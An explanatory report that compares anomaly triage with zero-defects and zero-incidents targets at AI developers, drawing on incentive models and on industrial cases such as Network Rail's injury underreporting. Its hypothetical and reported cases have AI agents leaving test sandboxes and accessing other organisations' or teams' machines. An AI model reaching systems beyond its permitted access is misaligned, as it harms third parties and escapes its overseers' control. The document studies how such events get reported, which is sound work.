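# Anomaly triage and zero-defects mandates in AI developers' incident reporting

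## What is the difference between triaging anomalies and demanding zero defects?

In anomaly triage, staff record every observation that departs from what they specified or expected, and somebody then ranks the records by likely harm, cost and frequency to decide who must act and how fast. A zero-defects mandate is a management rule that counts any recorded defect as a failure of the people responsible for it. The phrase "zero defects" comes from American missile production in the early 1960s; Lockheed Martin's *Zero Defects* traces it to the Martin Company's plant in Orlando.

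The choice between the two rules now matters to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their products increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and agents do unexpected things. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) coded 18 documented incidents in which agents departed from their rules. In several, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers. How early a company learns of such behaviour depends partly on how it treats employees who report it.

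### One log entry under two regimes

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier developer is reading the log of a test in which an agent had to repair a broken script. The agent worked inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which it should have been able to reach only one download server. The log shows that it connected to a different machine, where another team keeps its old results. The agent listed the files there, changed nothing, and then finished repairing the script.

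Suppose the company triages. The engineer opens a record titled "unexpected connection from test agent to results server" and writes down what she saw. The form has no space for whose fault it was. A colleague on triage duty estimates how much harm such a connection could do, searches the logs, finds four more from the past two weeks, and guesses that closing the gap will take half a day. The record goes to the infrastructure team with a Friday deadline. With triage, there is always a risk that a record like this will go to the bottom of a long list instead.

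Now suppose the department is under a zero-defects mandate and has promised a quarter without containment failures. The count stands at zero, and it affects both the manager's bonus and the next performance review of the man who configured the sandbox. If the engineer files a record, the count goes to one. She may file it anyway, as plenty of people would. But she could instead ask her colleague to restore the missing firewall rule, which takes him ten minutes, or decide that an agent which touched nothing did not really escape.

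The mandate may have done some good, perhaps by getting the colleague to check his firewall more often. And if she does walk over and tell him, the gap gets closed. But the company doesn't learn that there was a gap, so nobody looks for the other four connections, warns the teams that copied the same configuration, or asks why an agent assigned to fix a script was looking around on other machines.

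Harmless events easily go unnoticed because outsiders rarely complain about them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real cases in which its Claude models, supposedly in a simulation without internet access, got into third parties' systems because of a misconfiguration. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), two of the first three organisations affected did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had found those three cases by searching some 141,000 transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. This is independent detection, which means finding a problem without relying on the person who could have reported it.

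Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case was found only after staff came across them in August. People still catch many problems that machines miss. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

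### What to call it

IEEE (2010), the engineers' professional association, describes an anomaly in its standard as any "abnormality, irregularity, inconsistency, or variance from expectations". The 1993 edition had treated the word as a synonym for error, fault, failure, glitch, gripe and several others. The revision kept "anomaly" in the title but relied mainly on narrower terms, because IEEE considered the word too broad for precise communication. The breadth is useful for reporting, though, because a person can record an anomaly before anyone has decided whether it is a fault.

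Each of the narrower terms applies only if something further is true. A defect is a flaw in the product or process that needs repair or replacement. Here, the defect is that a firewall rule was missing, possibly for weeks before any agent ran. A failure is an event in which a system does not do what it is required to do. The sandbox failed when it let the connection through. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not.

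Small changes to the engineer's case change which words apply:

| Version of the case | Anomaly | Defect | Failure | Incident | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes through the gap, lists the files and changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent deletes the other team's results | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The engineer spots the gap before any agent has run | yes | yes | no | no | no |
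| The gap leads only to an empty machine where no damage is possible | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The machine is a decoy that the test team opened on purpose without telling the engineer | yes | no | no | no | no |

Only "anomaly" fits every version, and the engineer looking at her log does not yet know which version she is in. That is the practical case for the neutral word. *Recording problems (incident count metrics)*, a text on software measurement, gives the same advice in other vocabulary: log unexpected behaviour as an "incident", and call it a failure only after comparing it with the required behaviour, because the cause may turn out to be hardware or an operator's mistake. (The same text reserves "anomaly" for minor faults that are unlikely to cause failures by themselves. Usage in the field is a mess.)

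What counts as "required" also depends on the organisation, because IEEE leaves each one to name the specification, contract or plan that determines which behaviour is a failure. This is fairly simple for a sandbox but harder for the agent. If nobody told the agent to leave other machines alone, it did its job and arguably did not fail, and a manager with a clean record to protect will find that reading attractive.

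Definitions of AI incidents also differ on whether near misses count. Sidhu and colleagues show that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm" events, while the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems.

### Three meanings of "zero defects"

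"Zero defects" can mean an aspiration, a working standard or a score, and people who argue about it often mean different things. *Zero-defects code* (Mason, 1989), a ten-page memo to Microsoft's application developers and testers, uses the phrase in all three senses.

Zero defects can be an aspiration. Mason called it the "Holy Grail of programming" and admitted that there would be bugs whatever anyone did. When zero defects is only an aspiration, nobody is penalized when a bug turns up.

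As a working standard, zero defects means fixing each defect before moving on. Mason's rule, under the heading "Fix it now", was to stop work on the new feature, forget the schedule and repair the fault, so that a clean copy of the product always existed. *The Joel Test* (Joel on Software, 2000) gives the same account of what Microsoft meant, and adds that many programmers giggled at the name because it sounded as if management hoped to lower the bug count by decree. The practice was a reaction to schedules that rewarded only speed. In one story, a programmer who had to calculate the height of a line of text wrote code that always returned 12 and waited for the bug report.

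When zero defects is used as a score, a company judges people by it. Mason wanted code quality to be as important as any other criterion in performance reviews, and he wanted programmers to feel embarrassed by their bugs. Yet in the same memo he blamed the bugs on Microsoft's methods, not its people. The US Department of Defense's *A Guide to Zero Defects* (1965) is similarly inconsistent. Near the start, the department insisted that zero defects is a voluntary programme and "not an employee evaluation technique". A few pages later, it told administrators to set numerical goals, to have managers divide them among groups and individuals, and to measure a person's achievement against that of others doing the same task. It also asked workers to report causes of error on a special form, so even a programme that includes a score can allow for reports.

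Critics of the working standard object that it wastes effort. InfoQ's *zero defect systems* (2011) sets out the argument that a team should first check how severe and how frequent a bug is, then how much work the fix would take and what else it might break, since every fix can introduce new problems. In Microsoft's *Larry's rules of software engineering, Part 3*, an engineer reports that some very old programs produce one or two new bugs a month forever, enough to keep a developer from starting anything new, and recommends ranking which bugs people must fix. A team can follow that advice and still fix serious bugs immediately, and neither side of this debate has a motive to hide bugs.

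The score is where the motive comes in, and the dispute over zero defects is mainly about the score. A mandate attaches it to defects. A zero-incidents target attaches it to events: the goal is no incidents in a period, and management judges success by the number reported. A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Let *n* be the number of anomalies that staff notice, and *r* the reporting rate, the share of those that they go on to report. Management sees only the product:

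recorded anomalies = *r* × *n*

A team can bring that product to zero by having nothing to notice (*n* = 0) or by reporting nothing (*r* = 0). Lowering *r* takes none of the skill, money and time needed to lower *n*. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make a related point about public databases in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, where they
 note that a raw count of AI incidents mixes people's readiness to report with how widely the systems are used and how often each use does harm.

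### Where a report can disappear

Reporting also involves several steps, which researchers on workplace injuries describe as a series of filters. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, traced how cases drop out at successive steps of documentation and found that workers repeatedly risk adverse consequences for trying to complete those steps. At an AI developer, a report has to pass through at least three steps: from the employee to a manager, from the team to the company's leadership, and from the company to government, peers or the public.

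Fear matters most between employee and manager. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies of American workers in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*. They describe the worker's own report as the first step of the process, and many workers meet obstacles there. The engineer with her log entry is at this step, and if she says nothing, the later stages have nothing to work on.

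Whether a report passes from the team to the leadership depends mainly on judgement. A manager with the engineer's record has to decide whether the leadership needs to know about it, and can get this wrong without being afraid of anyone. Hindsight makes such decisions look easier than they are. OpenAI has recorded that its agents were messaging one another in an unexpected way in May 2026, two months before agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

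Whether a report leaves the company depends mostly on law and commercial interest. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* notes that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings externally. Legal duties only partly make up for this. Under the definitions that Sidhu and colleagues quote from the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, the engineer's harmless event would most likely trigger no duty to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours, which legally protect those who come forward. For now, outsiders can study only what is disclosed, a limitation that Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge in their own 18 cases.

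The division is rough, since managers can be frightened too and companies fear lawsuits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* lists employees' fear of reporting alongside complicated definitions and employers who do not know the rules. But one remedy cannot replace another. Promising not to punish the engineer does not change a statute that excludes harmless events, and even the broadest statute cannot make a company report what its engineer never wrote down.

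Suppose staff notice 1,000 anomalies in a year and report half of them. Managers pass a tenth of those reports to leadership, and the company discloses a tenth of what leadership sees, which is five reports. If the company removed all fear and staff reported every anomaly, it would disclose ten. Triage should keep most of the other 990 inside the company, because most anomalies are trivial. A report is lost only if it never reaches someone who needed it in order to act.

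The argument for triage involves two claims, that punishing reports reduces them and that neutral names, together with estimates of cost and frequency, bring them back. Both mainly concern what employees report to their managers, and proving one does not prove the other. If the engineer's company renames its "containment failures" as "anomalies" but still ties her manager's bonus to the count, she has the same reason to keep quiet as before. If it scraps the bonus but keeps a form headed "failure report", she may well fill it in. Companies that adopt the neutral vocabulary may drop the punishment at the same time, so a rise in reports after such a reform is weak evidence that the vocabulary caused it.

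## When does a zero-incidents target lead people to hide problems?

A zero-incidents target gives people a reason to hide a problem when they expect reporting it to hurt them more than keeping quiet would. How often that happens depends on how the company treats failures and cover-ups, what help people get when they report a problem, and how likely someone is to discover it anyway.

### A model of the choice

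Suppose this time that the man who configured the engineer's sandbox is the first to spot the stray connection. Let *F* be the penalty he incurs once management knows about the failure, in lost bonus, a worse review and embarrassment. Under a strict target he incurs *F* whether he reports the failure or somebody else finds it, because the count goes up by one either way. If he conceals it and somebody finds it, he incurs a further penalty *C*. Reporting brings him a benefit *b*, such as a colleague's help with the repair. The chance that somebody else finds the failure independently is *q*.

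Reporting costs him *F* − *b*. Silence costs him *F* + *C* with probability *q*, and nothing otherwise. If he cares only about his own costs, he reports when

*F* − *b* < *q*(*F* + *C*)

or, rearranged, when *q* exceeds (*F* − *b*)/(*F* + *C*). Here is how that works out for *b* = 2 and *C* = 30. The units are arbitrary, but thousands of dollars will do.

| Cost of the failure (*F*) | Net cost of reporting (*F* − *b*) | Cost if found after concealment (*F* + *C*) | Reporting pays once *q* passes |
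|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 30 | always pays |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| 30 | 28 | 60 | 47% |
| 100 | 98 | 130 | 75% |

At *F* = 10, he should report unless he is fairly sure that nobody will look. At *F* = 100, reporting is in his interest only if the chance of discovery is at least 75%. He incurs the penalty for the failure for certain if he reports it, but only with probability *q* if he doesn't, so a larger penalty gives him more reason to stay silent.

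Management could counter this by punishing cover-ups more harshly, but *C* would have to rise from 30 to 390 to bring the threshold at *F* = 100 back down to 20%. Giving more help to people who report does little under a harsh target. Doubling *b* from 2 to 4 lowers the threshold from 20% to 15% when *F* is 10, but only from 75% to 74% when *F* is 100. If a report brings an afternoon of forms and no help, *b* is negative, and even someone with nothing to fear may not report.

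### What the model leaves out

The model starts after the failure happens, so it leaves out the main argument for penalties, that *F* makes people careful beforehand. When a harsher penalty lowers the count, people may be having fewer problems as well as reporting fewer of them.

Suppose that the chance of detection is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across a company's failures, and that staff know the chance in each case. With *F* at 10, they have 100 failures in a year and report the 80 with a detection chance above 20%. Then the company raises *F* to 100. People take more care, and failures drop to 75, but staff report only about 18 of them. The company finds some of the unreported failures by other routes, about 2 before the change and 21 after it. The number of failures that management never hears of therefore rises from 18 to about 35, even though there are fewer in total.

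Whether this is a good trade depends on the failures. If each one does its damage immediately and there is nothing to learn from it, 75 is better than 100. If the hidden ones tend to recur, or other teams have copied the faulty configuration, the company is probably worse off.

Dropping penalties altogether can also backfire. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across American states from 1989 to 2003, when some states offered protection to firms that audited themselves and reported their own environmental violations. Limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it, which Guerrero and Innes attributed to firms having less reason to prevent pollution. Engineers reporting to a manager are in a different position from firms reporting to a regulator, but *F* probably also affects how careful people are inside a company.

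The model also leaves out honesty. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) follow the convention in economics and use honesty only as a tie-breaker, so that a person tells the truth when exactly indifferent. Real people are more honest than that. The US Department of Defense's 1965 guide to zero defects said that the typical employee does not try to cover up or minimize his own mistakes. The department was promoting a programme, and its evidence was "the experience of many organizations", but most readers will know colleagues who fit the description. The thresholds measure how much pressure people are under, and many people will report problems despite considerable pressure.

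Loyalty can discourage or encourage reporting. In the original version of the case, the engineer's own *F* is small, and concern for her colleague and her manager holds her back. Someone else in her position might feel more loyalty to the team whose server the agent got into.

Doubt about whether the event matters probably does more damage than dishonesty. If the man can later explain, perhaps sincerely, that he didn't think an agent listing a few files counted as a containment failure, there is no cover-up to punish, and *C* falls to about zero. The threshold then rises from 20% to 80% at *F* = 10, and to 98% at *F* = 100.

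### Charging less for a reported failure

So far *F* has been the same whether someone reports a failure or somebody else discovers it. Kaplow and Shavell model a case where the two are treated differently. An authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on those it finds to have done harm. Anyone who comes forward first receives a smaller sanction *r* and avoids the examination. People come forward if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.

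For the man with the sandbox, suppose *F* is 100 and *q* is 20%. If he stays silent, he loses 26 on average (20% of 130). Suppose the company keeps the penalty of 100 for failures that others discover but lowers it to 28 for one he reports. He then also loses 26 by reporting, because the help he gets is worth 2 units to him. If the penalty for reporting is below 28, he reports.

Leniency of this kind need not make people careless. Before the discount, a person would have kept quiet about a failure and taken his chances, so he expected to lose 26. With the discount, he reports the failure and still expects to lose 26. He has the same reasons to be careful, and the company now hears about the failure. It also spends less on detection, because it doesn't need to investigate people who have already confessed.

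Kaplow and Shavell write about law enforcement and mention workplaces only briefly, giving the example of an employer that treats staff who admit to drug use or pilfering better than staff it catches. They point out that the reduction in punishment for confessing should be large when investigators have little evidence and small when they have a lot. An AI developer applying this would treat an engineer who reports a connection before anyone asks about it more gently than one who reports it after the log search has begun.

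A plain count of incidents can't include such a discount, because it rises by one whether an incident is reported or discovered. A company could keep two counts, or count only the incidents people failed to report, but then it would no longer have a zero-incidents target.

Even a well-chosen discount will not persuade everyone to report. Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons: the reduction may be too small, people may underestimate the risk or not realise what they have done, or they may know that their own detection is unlikely. The third reason can apply to engineers, who often know which logs nobody reads. Someone who puts *q* at zero will report only if the penalty for reporting, *F*, is smaller than the benefit of reporting, *b*. That is an argument for non-punitive reporting, under which the company does not use a good-faith report to punish the person who made it. Such a policy loses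 some deterrence, at least for people who would otherwise have expected to be caught.

### Penalties that discourage looking

People can only hide a problem they already know about. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) deals with the earlier decision of whether to look for problems at all. Its example is the Coors Brewing Company, which paid for an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's own investigation.

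In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm first decides whether to investigate and then whether to fix any problem it finds. An investigation leaves documents and witnesses behind, which makes the regulator more likely to catch whatever the firm leaves unfixed. The model uses a 30% chance of being caught if the firm has investigated and 15% if it hasn't. To give a firm that knows about a $1 million harm the right incentive to fix it, the regulator sets the fine at $3.33 million, so that the expected fine equals the harm. But a firm that never investigated faces only a 15% chance of the same fine, so it expects to pay $500,000. An investigation can also find problems that would cost more to fix than the harm they do, in which case it only raises the firm's chance of a fine.

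The same thing can happen in a team with a zero-incidents target. In the formula for recorded anomalies, *r* × *n*, *n* counts only the anomalies that staff notice. If the team reads its logs less often, *n* falls while the sandbox leaks as much as before. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, and promising to be kind to people who report would not help, because staff can't report leaks they haven't noticed.

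Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is a larger fine for firms that did not investigate. With their numbers, that fine would be $6.67 million, which makes a firm's expected fine the same whether or not it investigates. Criminal law usually does the opposite and punishes people more for what they knew. Because a regulator usually cannot tell whether a firm has investigated, much of the article covers substitutes, such as extra fines for harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. An employer is better placed than a regulator because it can check whether a team carried out its log review.

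They are wary of relying on disclosure alone, because a firm might confess to small violations in the hope that the regulator will then overlook its serious ones. Some later evidence fits this worry. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) examined a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that cuts fines for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The violations that firms disclosed were minor compared with those that the agency's audits uncovered. A company that rewards reporting could likewise receive many reports of harmless anomalies but no report of a serious one.

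### Paying for the count

An incident count does not capture the work of looking for problems, writing reports that other teams can use, or helping someone else trace a fault. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show how bonuses for other tasks can affect such unmeasured work. They model a worker who divides attention among several tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus based on whatever the employer can measure. If the worker's fatigue depends only on total attention, a bigger bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer has a good measure of one task and workers respond strongly to money.

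They illustrate this with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and clear writing to drill whatever the tests covered. A footnote adds that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating. A bonus for a low incident count invites both responses. A team can neglect its log reviews, much as a teacher might neglect untested skills, or cheat by leaving an incident out of the record.

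Rewarding people for each report instead does not solve the problem. Microsoft's *Larry's rules of software engineering #2*, by the engineer Larry Osterman, is about managers who rated software testers by the number of bugs they filed. To stop testers from filing rubbish, the managers counted only bugs that developers fixed. Testers then split one report about a badly laid-out dialog box into two, and fought any developer who closed a report as "by design". Osterman thought a tester who spent two weeks finding four serious security flaws was probably worth more than one who found 20 trivial bugs in the same time, but the second tester would score higher. So the benefit *b* in the model should be help with the repair, or thanks, rather than a bounty for each report.

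Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. At an AI developer, this would be a reason to give the review of sandbox logs to people whose pay does not depend on how well the sandbox performs.

### The case for zero defects

The original zero-defects programmes look better in this analysis than their reputation might suggest. In 1962 the Martin Company delivered a Pershing missile to the US Army ahead of the contract date, with no discrepancies in the hardware or the paperwork. Its managers decided that they had got perfection because, for once, they had insisted on it, and they built a programme around that idea. Martin reported that hardware defects fell by 54% over the first two years, under government audit. A before-and-after figure cannot show how much of the fall was due to the programme, but the fall is hard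 to explain by concealment. American defence contractors employed enormous numbers of inspectors, and a bad joint in a missile stays there for them to find, so *q* was high and the company did not depend on workers to report their own mistakes.

Philip Crosby, a quality manager on the Pershing programme who is usually credited with the idea of zero defects, later developed it in *Quality Is Free* (1979). He objected to the "acceptable quality level", a permitted share of defects, because he thought it taught people that mistakes were normal. This serious objection also applies to anomaly triage, where somebody is always deciding that a problem can wait. But Crosby also wanted companies to work out what defects cost them in money, much as triage does, and he blamed management for creating the opportunities for defects. W. Edwards Deming, an equally famous quality expert, rejected the slogan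 and told managers to get rid of targets that demanded zero defects from the workforce.

The best feature of the early programmes was error-cause removal, a procedure set out in the Department of Defense guide. When a worker filled in the form for reporting causes of error, the supervisor had to look into the problem promptly, and the worker was entitled to an answer, including the reasons if management refused to act. One man who replaced fluorescent lights carried his ladder on top of the cart that held the tubes, and he sometimes broke some. He suggested putting hooks on the side of the cart. His supervisor had them made, fewer tubes broke, and the man received an award under the suggestion scheme.

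In the model, the form raised *b* and lowered *F*, because the worker got his hooks and some money, and the blame for the breakages shifted to the cart. The department estimated that supervisors could correct 90% of such conditions themselves, which matters because workers soon stop filling in a form if nothing gets fixed. The department also warned against publicly displaying charts of individual performance, and told administrators to treat a jump in reported defects as a sign that a supervisor needed help. Its follow-up volume, *Zero Defects: The Quest for Quality* (1968), opens with the premise that most people want to do the right thing but also want to be heard.

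Harlan Mills of IBM reached a similar ideal for software in a different way. In his Cleanroom method, programmers write code as if they had no computer to run it on. Mason explained to his Microsoft colleagues in the 1989 memo that programmers review the code with their peers again and again until they are sure it will run the first time, and that in Mills's experience it nearly does. Programmers have little opportunity to hide a bug, because other people read the code before it runs and a separate team then tests it.

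Mason's own rules combine shame with considerable protection. He told programmers to let the schedule slip when problems came up, and Mike Maples, a senior manager, had promised him to back any schedule they could defend as realistic. He proposed to measure success by how quickly a finished program could ship, which nobody can improve for long by leaving bugs out of a database. He also required anyone who fixed a bug to work out why it had happened, look for others like it and tell the rest of the project, because "bugs travel in swarms".

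Steven Sinofsky, then a new programmer at Microsoft, writes in Hardcore Software's *006. Zero Defects* that managers had been praising developers who declared features finished when they weren't, and testers then found hundreds of basic faults. In a comment on Sinofsky's account, a participant in the retreat that led to the memo adds that the group was stuck and blaming one another until Mason described how he had contributed to the problem. After that the others became "at least a little honest". This is one recollection from decades later, but it suggests that people began to talk because they saw someone senior admit a fault and suffer nothing for it.

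Sinofsky credits the memo with starting a culture of shipping on time, and points to the spreadsheet program Excel 3.0, which shipped 11 days late and in very good shape. Excel was already in development when the memo appeared, so this is weak evidence. He also recalls a colleague's advice, which he calls a bit cynical, to write in his first performance review that he would practise zero defects in everything he did.

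In an article for Microsoft, Osterman describes how some managers later applied the slogan. The number of known bugs normally rises while testers work through new code and falls once developers stop adding features and catch up. Managers tried to prevent the rise by forbidding developers to write anything new while they had active bugs in the database. On large projects this did not shorten development. Some old bugs needed rewrites that could have broken hundreds or thousands of other programs, so they stayed in the database unfixed and held up everything else. Osterman does not say that anyone hid a bug, but under such a rule each new record keeps a developer from the work he enjoys, which is itself a small *F*.

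He suggested limiting the number of open bugs per developer instead of requiring zero. Another Microsoft article describes a milder target called zero bug bounce, which a team reaches on the day when every bug in the database is, even if only for a moment, either new or safe to postpone until the next version. A bug filed that morning counts as new, so reporting it does not affect the result. People can keep reporting problems openly under a zero target if it exempts new reports in this way, or if other people count the defects, as in the missile plants.

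### Where concealment is likely

A company can blame people harshly and still learn about its problems if it has other ways to find them. When *F* is 100 and the chance of detection is 90%, a person does better by reporting. Concealment becomes likely when detection depends on the person who would be blamed. In an extreme example from Microsoft, a team's only tester goes on holiday for two weeks while the developers fix the few bugs he has already found, which leaves the program with no known bugs. The equivalent at an AI developer is a test in which only one engineer reads the logs and the agent does nothing that an outsider would notice.

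Ambiguity about what counts as an incident makes the problem worse because people can decide whether an event counts before anyone records it. If an employee asks his manager whether an agent really "escaped", they may well agree that it didn't, and neither needs to feel that they have hidden anything.

Pay and release dates raise *F* for everyone whose bonus or launch depends on the count, including colleagues who might otherwise have spoken up. The increase is largest at the end of the quarter or just before a release, when there is the least time to discover an unreported problem before the product reaches users. Mason admitted that his colleagues cut corners and ignored signs of serious problems when a schedule was in danger, even though they risked only delaying a word processor.

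In the sandbox case, all these conditions can hold at once. Suppose *F* is 100 because a release depends on the count, and *C* is zero because the event is ambiguous. If the company introduced an automatic log search that caught half of all such connections, the man would still do better to keep quiet, since the threshold is 98%. If the company instead removed the count from his review and the release decision, *F* would fall to around zero, and he would have a reason to report even if nobody searched the logs.

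## What happened to reporting in other industries when reports were punished or protected?

Researchers have studied how far blame suppresses reporting by interviewing people after a scandal, comparing firms that already differed, or counting reports before and after a change in the rules. They have not run the ideal experiment, which would punish reports in a randomly chosen half of workplaces and protect them in the rest.

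### Missing injuries on Britain's railway

In April 2010 Britain's rail regulator noticed that Network Rail, which runs most of the country's track, and its contractors were reporting about one lost-time injury for every major injury. Under the injury-reporting regulations, known as RIDDOR, major injuries include most broken bones, while lost-time injuries are those that keep a person from normal duties for more than three days. The ratio was odd because the less serious injuries ought to be much more common.

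Network Rail agreed to an outside inquiry by RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, published as *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011). RSSB held 81 interviews, examined the accident databases and opened a confidential reporting line. It estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries, 37% to 42% of the total, had gone unreported over five years in two divisions, Maintenance and Infrastructure Projects. Most of the unreported injuries were in Infrastructure Projects, where the injured were mainly contractors' staff.

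| Lost-time injuries recorded per major injury | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Later in 2010, after Network Rail re-explained the rules | 2.9 | 2.5 |

RSSB estimated the number of missing injuries by assuming a true ratio of about three to one and treating the shortfall as underreporting. In British construction, where the work is fairly similar, the recorded ratio was about two to one. Using that ratio would give fewer than 300 missing injuries, though it may be too low because construction firms probably underreport as well. The gap was clearly large, but its size depends on a guess about the true ratio.

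The interviews are better evidence of why people kept quiet, although RSSB warned that they were not a statistical sample. Network Rail gave teams certificates for 100, 200, 300 and 365 days without a reportable injury, and posted named lists on notice boards. Maintenance units also competed in a safety league table, and those in the bottom ten had to explain themselves to a director. In 2009/10 a unit lost only 50 points directly for a reported lost-time injury, but an average unit of 430 people would lose another 4,300 if it also lost its 365-day certificate because of the injury.

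Some of this pressure rested on a misunderstanding. Visits and inspections by managers made up about 40% of a typical unit's score, and when Network Rail recalculated the table without the injury measures, no unit moved by more than nine places. But frontline staff believed that injuries mattered most. Section managers believed they had to go to London for a reprimand after each reportable accident, but the meetings seem to have been group discussions about safety. Staff thought that time off after an accident counted against them like sick leave, although their managers could choose not to count it. If nobody explains a fairly lenient policy to the people it covers, they may report as little as they would under a harsh one.

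Other fears were better founded. Callers to the confidential line said managers withheld overtime from people who reported accidents or gave them bad shifts. Network Rail was cutting jobs, and staff worried that reporting an accident would make them more likely to be made redundant. Contractors knew that Network Rail considered their accident rates when it chose whom to hire. Staff at the maintenance units noticed that some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?" Some line managers deliberately kept the notice about the confidential line from their teams.

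Bonuses seem to have mattered less. RSSB found no formula linking Network Rail's bonuses to the accident rate and concluded that bonuses had not been a significant cause of underreporting. But accident rates or league-table scores counted in some managers' performance ratings, and one person at a contractor said that a single reportable accident cut the company bonus by 10% to 15%. Because Network Rail had underreporting without an incident count in its bonus formula, removing the count from such a formula may not cure underreporting elsewhere.

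After the re-briefing clarified the rules, staff recorded 82 lost-time injuries in about six months, against 32 in the same part of the previous year (last row of the table). But the total number of minor injuries on the system barely changed, going from 835 to 801, so staff had apparently been recording many of these injuries all along, in a category that did not count. This is compatible with RSSB's judgment that most of the underreporting was deliberate, because an injured man who came in and struggled through a few days of light work, with his colleagues' help, could turn a lost-time injury into a minor one on paper.

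Network Rail also added checks on accident reports at about the same time, and it removed the injury penalties from the league table. The regulator was watching too, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from each change. RSSB concluded that quantitative targets can work in a mature enough culture, and that the damage came from combining targets with Network Rail's culture. That may be right, but it is hard to test, because any company whose target failed can be called too immature afterwards.

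### Rewards for a clean record

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting dangerous conditions. Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, whether such schemes suppress reports more generally.

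People who cite GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) as evidence that safety incentive schemes don't discourage injury reporting tend to overstate its strength. GAO reviewed 26 American studies of workplace safety from 2001 to 2011. Six evaluated incentive schemes, and only two of those looked at reporting, neither of which found an effect. One studied rewards for safe behaviour, such as suggesting improvements, which give nobody a reason to hide an injury. The other studied rewards for low injury rates, but it was a survey of nurses in two states that measured how often they thought people reported injuries. Its null result is very weak evidence that the schemes are harmless.

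The opposing case, that rewards for low injury rates discourage reporting, was mainly opinion. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed said such rewards may have this effect, especially when the injury is easy to hide, the prize is large and the whole team would lose it. They also said nobody had shown this properly because researchers could not see workers' medical records and so could not identify injured workers who had not reported. The best evidence GAO found on a related policy came from a large retail chain, where drug testing after accidents seemed to discourage workers from reporting minor injuries they could conceal.

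GAO's survey of manufacturers provides firmer numbers. An estimated 22% rewarded low injury rates in 2010, while 69% had systems for disciplining unsafe behaviour. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates rewarded low rates, compared with 13% of the others. Their position resembles that of Network Rail's contractors, because a customer who asks for injury rates as a sign of safety also gives the supplier a reason to keep reported rates low.

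*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared two sets of injury records for 38 construction firms: the files of an insurance programme that handled all their workers' claims, and the log that each firm kept for the government. The study also surveyed 1,390 employees about how seriously their firm took safety. Firms with a poor safety climate had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for firms with a good one.

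This is the best design among the studies of blame, because a claim exists whether or not the employer logs it. But it measures whether firms log injuries that workers have already reported by filing a claim, not whether fear of a manager keeps workers from reporting. Firms with a poor climate may also just have kept worse records, and the comparison covers one industry under one insurance arrangement. The 47% is perhaps the more useful figure for planning a reform, because it means that almost half the injuries were missing from the firm's log even where workers thought well of its attitude to safety.

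### Zero policies and impossible paperwork

None of this evidence tests the slogan itself. Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty tried to do so in *UK construction safety* (2017), which compared large British builders that had adopted some form of "zero harm" or "zero accidents" with builders that had not. Neucom, a firm of accident investigators, gives the figures in a hostile review, *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020). Over four years, nine companies with zero policies had four deaths and 214 serious injuries, while eleven without them had no deaths and 135 serious injuries. Adjusted for turnover, the rates were about seven per £1 billion for companies with zero policies and six for those without.

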